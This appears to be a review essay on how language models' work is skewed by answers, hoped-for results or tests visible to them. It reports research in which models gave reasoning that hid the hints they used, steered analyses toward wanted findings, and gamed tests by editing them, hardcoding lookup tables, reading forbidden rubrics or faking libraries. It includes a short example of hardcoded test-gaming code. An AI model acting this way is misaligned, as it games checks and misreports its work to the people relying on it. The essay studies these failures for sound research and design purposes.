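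Liu and Chu compared newer models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were somewhat less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt. However, opinion statements in the prompt had more effect on larger models' support for other statements on similar topics. A large model might therefore avoid copying an instruction about code but still ask questions that lean toward implementation.

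*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, because it tested whether models repeat actions they have seen often. Google's Gemma 2 models were given a history of presses on ten buttons with different rewards, in which one button was pressed repeatedly. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model chose it 14% of the time, not far above the 10% expected by chance, and tended to stick with the highest-reward button it had tried.

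Although this result seems to conflict with the steep slope that Yang and colleagues found for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a large model can have a steep slope and still behave sensibly. Schmied and colleagues counted choices, whereas the slope also reflects changes in the probability of actions that the model would almost never take.

### Telling the model not to do it yet

Adding "do not write any code yet" to a prompt may not stop a model from coding early, because it mentions the code once more. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested the equivalent for single words. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The model still used that word in 44% of answers when it had been very likely without the instruction, and in 5% when it had been unlikely.

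The prohibition usually reduced the forbidden word's probability, and most failures happened because the reduction was too small. But naming the word raised its probability in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. Of the 1,004 questions where the word's initial probability was below 20%, 62 were failures, and in those the instruction raised the probability by an average of 41 percentage points.

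So "do not write any code yet" will probably do more good than harm, especially in a model better at following instructions than this one. Rana suggests, but didn't test, wording that avoids naming the forbidden thing. For the booking tool, that could be "Ask only questions until I tell you to go on."

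## Reasoning towards a result that is already known or wanted

A specification should follow from the user's answers. If the model building the booking tool has already settled on a shared calendar, it may ask only about things a calendar can handle, then write a specification in which every stated reason supports a calendar. Those reasons could all be true, but the model didn't choose the design because of them, and different answers might not have changed it.

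A language model can reason towards a result whenever it sees that result before doing the work that should lead to it, whether someone has supplied the answer or only hopes for a particular one. Supplied answers are easier to study because a researcher can add one to an exam question and see what changes.

### Answers planted in the prompt

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether that text reveals what determined the answer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of difficult task. In one test, the user suggested an answer. In another, Turpin and colleagues reordered the choices in the solved examples in the prompt so that the right one was always (A).

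When Turpin and colleagues planted a hint toward a wrong answer, models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models argued for the wrong answers in steps that looked sensible, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the hint. These models are long obsolete, but later studies have kept the basic design of comparing answers to the same question with and without a hint.

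Models can also start from an answer and argue for it when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions with no hints added. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time, which suggests that the answer came first. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but they still did it.

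### A backward step seen inside a model

Those experiments detect a hint's influence by comparing what models write. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for that influence in a model's internal computation. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where floor means rounding down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the answer was therefore 4.

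Haiku had no calculator and no realistic way to compute that cosine. The value 0.8 is exactly 4 divided by 5, but it is wrong whether 23423 is in radians (the true value is about 0.76) or degrees (about 0.92).

The researchers traced the origin of the 0.8 in steps:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts. It consists of millions of features, each of which becomes active for something that a person can often recognize, such as a particular number.
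2. They ran the prompt and recorded the active features. They held the attention weights fixed and added correction terms, so that the substitute produced the same output as the original model on this prompt.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed directly to later features and to the model's next token. Dropping the weak contributions left a graph of the main routes from prompt to output.
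4. They grouped features with similar roles and followed the graph back from the 0.8. An important route began at the 4 in the user's hint and combined it with the coming multiplication by 5.

The researchers can test a graph like this by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

So the model had worked out which cosine would make the answer 4. With a hint of 3, the same method would give a cosine of 0.6. For comparison, the researchers asked for floor(5 × √0.64), where the square root is 0.8. The written steps looked much the same, but this time the graph showed the model computing the root.

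This is one example in one small model. The method holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the example is unusually direct evidence that a visible answer can determine an earlier step, and that the written steps may not show this.

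### Whether the reasoning mentions the hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the hint test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six kinds of hint, some innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others improper, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorized access.

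When a model switched to the hinted answer, Chen and colleagues checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%, with lower rates on harder questions. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it omitted the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned it.

Sometimes the reasoning is plainly false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using it. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, meaning their reasoning better reflected what produced the answer. The comparison covered only hints that gave a user's opinion. Part of the problem may also be which text the reader sees, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026)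 describes a divergence between the thinking text and the final answer in open-weight models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the omission doesn't prove that the reasoning was invented. A student who looks at the answer key and then solves the problem properly has written nothing false. For someone dividing a task into phases, it matters more whether the hint changed the work, and only comparing the work with and without the hint can show that.

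### Checking an answer and inventing support for it

A known answer can be harmless, or even useful. If someone proposes x = 3 as a solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model can substitute it and get 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. This is a good check wherever the 3 came from, because a wrong answer such as x = 4 would fail it, giving 2 instead of 0. In the cosine example, however, the model worked backwards from the answer to produce the step that should have tested it, so almost any hint would have passed.

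A designer can therefore check whether each step could have contradicted the known answer. Running code against tests could do so, as could computing a result before opening the answer file, but asking interview questions chosen to suit a calendar could not. Planning backward from a goal is often sensible, as long as something then checks the steps from start to goal.

### Data analysis with a result in mind

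An analyst has to decide which cases to include, what to control for and how to measure the outcome, and each decision may have several reasonable options. A model could therefore reach a wanted result without making a clear mistake.

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this on data they had invented, so they knew the correct answer. In the data, hospital prices rose after mergers in three of six departments. A competent analysis that pooled all departments and months would find a rise of around 2%. One version of the prompt said "I want to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two said "I want to show that" they do, or that they do not. Fourteen models received each version 30 times, except Google's, which received each 15 times.

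The best models' estimates tended to move toward the result the user wanted. When asked to show no rise, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates than they did under neutral wording. The data were the same in both cases, so the request moved the estimates away from a known truth.

Allen and Peterson also conclude that the most accurate models are often the most easily swayed, but this conclusion is less secure. They measure swaying in each department by dividing the drop in the estimate by the neutral estimate. In three departments the true effect is zero, so an accurate model's neutral estimates there will be close to zero, and a trivial change can produce a huge ratio.

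They also count a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model that still calculated a 1.8% rise but called it insignificant would be recorded as estimating zero. Some of the shift may therefore come from how the models described their numbers.

### Opposite beliefs and the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a belief instead of asking them for a particular result. One of the study's four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short paragraph stating a view for or against immigration and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

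Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The average gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analyzed the same data. The gap shrank but remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes.

Because the agents logged every analysis, Miao and colleagues could see when the gap arose. It was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. In one pair of logs, both agents found nearly the same small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries had probably distorted it and tried another method. That concern was legitimate, but an agent that raises it only about unwelcome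 results will end up with results that fit its position.

Newer models don't seem to do this. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts and corrected data. The last column below shows the average difference between the two groups' z-statistics, which measure how strongly a result stands out from chance.

| Model | Anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive effect | Difference in z |
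|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 |

This is a strong null result, since the older model still showed the effect under the same procedure.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found that a stated belief had no meaningful effect on the estimates. They gave the same immigration question to two agents that came between those generations, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.5. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their choices of method. But the average estimate in both agents only went from −0.008 to −0.007, a negligible change in the opposite direction from the belief.

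### A request for something compelling

Alizadeh and colleagues then gave a blunter instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Agent | No addition | Stated belief | Told to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

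Claude Code's estimates barely moved, so nearly all of the change was in the conclusion. In half of the ordinary runs, the conclusion quoted a rule the agent had written beforehand for what would count as support, compared with only 2 of the 20 that included the instruction. Most of the runs with the instruction had no explicit rule in the plan, which left the agent free to decide after seeing the numbers.

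An agent that selects favorable results on request is following instructions, so this isn't a hidden distortion. It does suggest an easy precaution of writing the rule for the verdict before the analysis and making the conclusion follow it. Codex rarely wrote such rules yet barely changed its verdicts, so lacking a rule isn't enough to cause the problem.

Gunsilius and colleagues used a much more innocent-sounding request. They simulated an employment program with 2,000 participants and no effect on anything, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at most 0.05. Because the program had no effect, a single test chosen in advance would give a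 significant result about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 97 of 99 datasets. The rates for GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were 88%, 74% and 54%.

The data had nine outcomes at two dates, which makes 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Opus's 54% is roughly what an analyst would get by running the obvious tests and reporting the best. Reaching Luna's 98% would take more searching, for example through different subgroups or control variables.

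To detect such selection in a single analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent in fresh copies of its workspace on random parts of the data. They check whether it picks its original analysis more often when that analysis looks good. If a is the share of reruns that pick it when its p-value is at least as low as the reported p, and b is the share otherwise, the selection multiplier is

m = a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

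and the corrected p-value is m × p. In one test, on a famous dataset about minimum wages, Luna reported p = 0.0252. It picked the same analysis in 12.6% of favorable reruns and 7.2% of the others, which gives m = 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection on the same data, with a multiplier of about 1. It declined to lead with the most striking result because it had already looked at about 30. Sonnet sometimes recognized the dataset, but disguising the data changed little.

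In another test, the request came from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted a compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna led with a negative effect of immigration on welfare support, which such a client would probably not want. It led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 repeated runs, and in 11 of 20 when the client was anti-immigration. Yet its multiplier was 2.42. Luna seems to have favored results that looked strong, regardless of which result the client wanted. In its log, it nonetheless described one of its searches as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

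Gunsilius and colleagues compare the agents in the simulated program with a test fixed in advance, not with agents that received a neutral request. Some of the selection may therefore be what these agents do with any open-ended dataset, rather than an effect of knowing what comes next.

### Judges told what their verdict will cause

Developers often use one model to grade another's output. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three grading models labeled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, with and without a notice about the consequences of their scores. One notice said that the model being graded would be retrained if it scored low, and another that it would be permanently shut down. A third said that it would be released to millions of people if it scored high.

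The largest drop that looked reliable was in a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Without a notice, it marked 33.1% of subtly harmful responses from one safety dataset as unsafe, but with the notice about release it marked only 23.3%. On a second dataset, the same notice raised its rate from 34.9% to 37.2%.

Overall the judges became slightly more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but averaging their detailed results for the two safety datasets gives a fall of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, notice, dataset and type of response in those results, the judges were more lenient in 46, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10.

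The stated consequences probably didn't cause this. A notice that the model could be released to millions of people should make a judge stricter, but on average it had the same effect as the other two notices. The experiment had no neutral notice of similar length, so any added paragraph might have had the same effect. Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek model's reasoning for words about the consequences and found none, which they interpret as a sign of hidden bias. But we would also expect this if the judge had mostly ignored the consequences.

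A judge may also know someone else's verdict in advance. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge grades an answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers give it a random number presented as an earlier judge's score. In another condition, the judge learns only that the work is a revision, which helps separate the effect of the score from that of the surrounding text. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the judge's independence. A judge doesn't need the earlier score to grade the current version, so a designer loses little by leaving it out.

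### Answering sub-questions separately

If seeing an answer can distort the steps that lead to it, a designer can have those steps done where the answer isn't visible. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) reports an early test of this idea. It compares ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into sub-questions. In one, the model wrote and answered all the sub-questions in a single context. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answered each sub-question in a fresh context that contained nothing else about the task, then combined the answers in a further context.

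When the prompts contained biasing cues like those of Turpin and colleagues, factored decomposition gave the most faithful reasoning. Splitting the question within one context looked less faithful than ordinary reasoning on this test, but more faithful when Radhakrishnan and colleagues altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Both methods split the question, so the factored version's advantage on the biased prompts probably came from using separate contexts. This is better evidence for withholding information between contexts than any of the practitioners' reports.

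Isolation made factored decomposition somewhat less accurate than ordinary chain of thought, and some sub-questions couldn't be answered without the missing context. For the booking tool, if a fresh context contained only "How long can it last?", nothing in it would show that "it" meant a booking. The isolation was also partial, because the model wrote the sub-questions with the whole question in its context, so a bias could still influence which ones it wrote.

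Later work shows that isolating only the final check isn't enough. Miao and colleagues had separate AI reviewers judge each reported analysis from a summary of its methods. The reviewers found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and they passed those from agents with opposing beliefs at similar rates. In a smaller sample, a majority of human experts passed 78%. Most of the analyses were sound individually, but a reviewer couldn't see the other 99 that the agent had tried.

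Rerunning the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues do, can expose that kind of selection because it repeats the choice of analysis as well as the analysis itself. In their simulated program, the correction reduced Luna's false findings from 98% to about 5%, but it took 640 reruns per analysis. With fewer reruns and a moderate real effect, the corrected test detected something in 50% of datasets, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. When the question allows it, choosing the analysis before looking at the data takes much less computation.

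### Training data written with the solution in view

Hindsight can also get into a model through its training data. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to plan proofs and has thousands of finished proofs but no plans. Another model can read each proof and write a plan that might have led to it. But it may write a plan nobody would have thought of without seeing the proof, such as "add and subtract 17x²". Training on plans like that teaches a model to state inspired guesses without teaching it how to find them.

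*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) proposes training one model on three tasks. In the hindsight task, the model sees a problem and its solution and writes the underlying idea. In the foresight task, it produces that idea from the problem alone. In the third, it solves the problem using the idea. The paper applies this method to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

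A teacher model, GPT-5.4 mini, can see the finished proofs when it writes the first 15,000 sets of ideas. Its prompt includes a rule against hindsight bias. The teacher must treat the proof as evidence for the idea, without copying it or retelling it step by step. It must avoid phrases such as "the proof does X" and must not rely on information that appears only after later steps, unless the starting point already suggests it.

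As a safeguard, the teacher also has to add a sentence explaining why someone could plausibly have chosen the plan from the starting point alone. The sentence is weak evidence that the plan was foreseeable, because the teacher can see the proof and has already written the plan when it adds the explanation. The hint experiments give reason to distrust this kind of justification. The sentence does no direct harm, because it isn't used as a training target.

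In a later stage with a better check, the model writes several candidate ideas for each problem, and the solver tries to use each one without access to the reference proof. If M of N attempts succeed and the successful proofs average ℓ steps, the idea's usefulness is M/N + η/ℓ, where η sets the size of the bonus for short proofs. The idea's score is reduced if its short version isn't much shorter than its detailed one. The best idea goes into the training data if its score is high enough.

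Because the solver doesn't see the proof, an idea can fail even if the hindsight model argued for it. This tests whether the idea is useful, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it. "Add and subtract 17x²" might be very useful even if nobody could have thought of it in advance. Simon and colleagues also point out that the solver might learn to ignore the idea and succeed without it. They have built the system but not yet tested it, so nobody knows how well the rule or the check works. A useful first experiment would give the foresight model new problems and measure how often it produces ideas like those in its training data.

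## Fitting the work to the tests, rubric or format that will follow

The booking prompt ends with "Then write code that passes the tests." The tests are meant to check that the code meets the specification. But if the model can read them while writing the code, the tests also reveal which required behavior will go unchecked, and the model can pass by implementing only the part of the specification they cover.

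The same could happen with a rubric the writer has read or a format the answer has to fit. Tests are the easiest case to study because a program can count the passes.

### A function with three visible tests

Suppose the specification asks for a function called digit_sum that adds up the digits of any integer, ignoring a minus sign. The model can see three tests, which expect 5 for the input 5, 3 for 12, and 4 for −40. This solution follows the specification:

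```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(abs(n)))
```

This one follows the tests:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return {5: 5, 12: 3, -40: 4}.get(n, 0)
```

The code looks up the three known inputs and returns 0 for anything else. A model could make a subtler mistake in good faith by dropping the minus sign and taking the remainder after dividing by 9. That also gives 5, 3 and 4, but it fails whenever the digits add up to 9 or more.

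All three solutions pass the visible tests. Three hidden tests tell them apart:

| Input | Correct answer | General solution | Remainder | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 99 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap Δ, which is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Here Δ is 0 for the general solution, 33 percentage points for the remainder and 67 for the lookup.

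In SpecBench, agents build 30 pieces of systems software from a specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. When asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, so both the model and the search software fitted the work to those tests.

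Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and failures more often resembled the remainder solution. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. Seeing the tests may have had little to do with this, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. The agents could see the visible tests in every run, so SpecBench can't show whether they would have written better software without them.

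### Tests that contradict the specification

If someone changes the second test so that digit_sum must return 4 for 12, the general solution fails, but a lookup table with the new value passes. Any code that passes must violate the specification to match the test.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such changes to 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real open-source projects. For the "one-off" version, Claude Sonnet 4 changed one expected value in the tests, and for the "conflicting" version it added a check that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that either the original human fix or the unchanged program could pass.

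The test covered eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and one from Alibaba (Qwen3-Coder). Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The models could still read and edit the test files, and they could submit several times, receiving feedback on what had failed.

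GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, where the ideal score is zero, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates depended on the instructions:

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser prompt | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict prompt, with an option to flag the task and stop | 9% | 12% | Much smaller drop |

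The wording mattered even more on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt changed from a loose request to pass the tests to the strict version. Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions raised the rate across all the models on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

Some models edited the tests, while others left them unchanged and wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of approaches.

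Zhong and colleagues then varied the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the unaltered benchmark. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but models could still write code for particular test cases.

The near-zero rate is unsurprising, because a model that has never seen a test that requires 4 for the digits of 12 has no reason to return 4. The result is useful confirmation that models can't follow tests they can't see, but it doesn't show that hiding tests leads to better code.

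Some of the drop on the unaltered benchmark is not a real loss either, because hiding the tests would also remove passes that relied on shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues read some of the unaltered runs that a monitoring model had flagged, and most did contain shortcuts.

The benchmark also has some bad tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the altered test files were broken, for example because they didn't compile. The original quality check would have missed them, because a correct fix fails a broken test file just as it fails a contradictory one. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to repair them and say so openly. That still breaks an instruction not to touch the tests, but it is very different from deceiving the user.

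### Current models

Newer Claude models do this less often. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each passed 28% to 30% of the tasks, and Fable 5 passed 18%. These runs allowed more steps than the 2025 ones, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with Opus 4.1's 50%. Liang and colleagues didn't try hiding the tests.

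Experience with legitimate test changes can raise the rate at which agents pass impossible tasks. Before some of the runs, the agents spent ten sessions updating tests that had gone out of date, and kept notes for later sessions. With those notes in its context, Opus 4.8 passed 74% of the impossible tasks instead of 29%. The increase was 19 points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5's rate barely changed. A note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test" was right when the agent wrote it, but a project's notes can affect what a model later does with visible tests as much as the tests themselves do.

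An agent may also find the expected answer. Some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, came with a project history that contained the official fix. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked passing runs for deliberate exploitation of loopholes like this. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which they confirmed exploitation.

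| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The settings differed between models, and a model that declines to look up a fix may fail the task and so not be counted. Luo and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only about 7 points of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The rate rose and fell steeply within a few model generations, so any rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the next model's rate.

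### What the tests tell a model that the specification doesn't

Tests can tempt a model to cheat, but hiding them also removes useful information. Tests show names, signatures (which inputs a function takes, and in what order) and conventions, such as whether an error produces a message or an empty result. A correct function named sum_digits would fail every test that calls digit_sum. Tests can also fill gaps in the specification. If it didn't say how to handle negative numbers, a test for −40 would show the expected result.

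Without this information, agents can fail every task. *InfraDev* (2026) asks agents to extend the software that trains and runs AI models. Each task has a detailed prompt that includes the interfaces the tests rely on. When the designers replaced this prompt with the developers' original description on one group of tasks, neither GPT-6 Sol nor DeepSeek V4 Pro completed any. The best result with the detailed prompt was 52.6%. The detailed prompts may have clarified other things too, but even a skilled agent could not guess the name of a function that only the tests mention.

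*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. Its agents add features to a project one request at a time, starting a fresh conversation for each. Cuadron and Gupta ran one experiment with the human-written tests for earlier requests in the project, then again without them. They hid the tests for the new feature both times.

With the earlier tests hidden, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 succeeded on the next request 93% to 95% of the time. Showing them the tests raised that rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, which eliminated more than half of the failures. Two other models had technical problems in one version or the other, so their scores can't be used for this comparison.

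Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the gain. The old tests show an agent when a change breaks something that used to work, and they leak the names, signatures and conventions that the next request relies on. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The visible tests also came from earlier requests, so the experiment doesn't quite test the effect of seeing the coming check. Those tests still counted in the grading, since new code mustn't break old features, but an agent couldn't use them to fake the new feature.

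As a compromise, the user could copy the booking tool's names and conventions from the test file into the specification and hide the test cases from the model. The model would then know that the function is called book_room and returns false when a room is taken, but not which rooms and times the tests use.

### Running the tests without reading them

Keeping the test cases secret may not stop a model from fitting its work to them if it can still run them. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave two coding agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for a different toolkit. A suite of 222 tests compared the new table with the original. Some agents could run the suite as they worked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Others didn't have the suite, and Ma and colleagues ran it on their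 work afterward.

The tests had to operate the table on a page, so they ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. An agent could therefore pass by putting the table's behavior in the demo instead of the library. Ma and colleagues checked whether each demo used four parts of its library, such as sorting and row selection.

| Agent | Could run the tests? | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which part of the library was missing or unused |
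|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 161–222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents that could run the tests got nearly perfect scores but often failed to deliver the library. In one run, GPT-5.5 scored 221 out of 222 by putting the whole application in one file, with no library. Without the tests, both agents built real libraries that lacked some of the behavior. In another run, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them. It scored 161 and also built a real library.

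To confirm that the demo did not use a library, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's working parts with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

These tests were correct and the agents couldn't read them, so neither contradictory tests nor leaked answers can explain the result. Half the runs with access to the suite included a reminder that it was an aid, not the goal. Claude delivered a working library in all three runs with the reminder and in one of three without it. GPT-5.5 ignored the reminder in both runs where it used the suite.

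Eighteen runs on one task are too few for the exact proportions to mean much. But the study compared the same task with and without access to the later check, and access made the requested product worse while raising its score. Judged by the score alone, this would have looked like an improvement. The BOBA comparison could miss the same problem because it counts only passes.

A designer can reduce the problem by testing what the user asked for. If the user wants a booking library, some tests should call the library directly instead of clicking through a web page. But adding tests doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25.

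### Rubrics that the writer can read

When the product is a piece of writing, a rubric serves as the test. Suppose the rubric for the booking specification awards one point each for covering permissions, double bookings and cancellations. A model that reads it will probably include all three, which is useful, but it could also earn the points by writing three headings with a vague sentence under each. It may also leave out recurring meetings, which matter to the user but aren't in the rubric.

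The cleanest way to test for SpecBench's gap in prose would be to have a model write with and without the rubric, then have judges grade both versions against that rubric and a second one the model never saw. If seeing the first rubric raises the score on that rubric but not on the second, the model has fitted its writing to the rubric.

The nearest evidence concerns whether agents go looking for a rubric. In one CheatBench task, an agent draws a picture for a competition. A configuration file reveals where the judges' rubric is, although the situation makes clear that contestants aren't meant to read it. Phan and colleagues counted how often agents deliberately opened it:

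| Agent | Runs in which it read the rubric |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.3 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 100% |

The differences between models don't obviously follow capability, and they aren't fixed either. Muse Spark's rate of reading the rubric went from 0% to 100% when Phan and colleagues ran it in general-purpose agent software instead of its developer's own. The rate also doesn't show whether reading the rubric changed the pictures. Still, an agent that seeks out a rubric presumably expects it to help its score.

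Training can teach a model to write for a grader even when its context contains no rubric. Phan and colleagues recount that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned, and to add excessive disclaimers to collect an honesty reward. Disclaimers belong in honest writing, but they are also easy to add for credit.

Models may be more likely to exploit a scoring rule they can see. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. Luo and colleagues cite the visibility of the scoring function as one possible reason for the difference. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that visibility matters.

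### Formats demanded before the reasoning is done

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. The format applies to the model's final answer, but it can also affect the reasoning that comes before.

Suppose a model is asked how many 45-minute bookings fit into the 510 minutes a room is open. If it can write freely, it will divide 510 by 45, get 11.3 and answer 11. But if the required format puts an "answer" field before a "reason" field, a model that writes from left to right has to commit to a number before it has written any working. In the "reason" field, it then justifies a number already in its context, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote steps to fit a user's hint.

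Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which compared free-form answers with increasingly strict formats. Strict formats tended to lower performance on reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification, where the model only has to pick a label. In one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason every time it had to write JSON. Letting the model answer freely first and then converting the answer to the required format avoided most of the loss.

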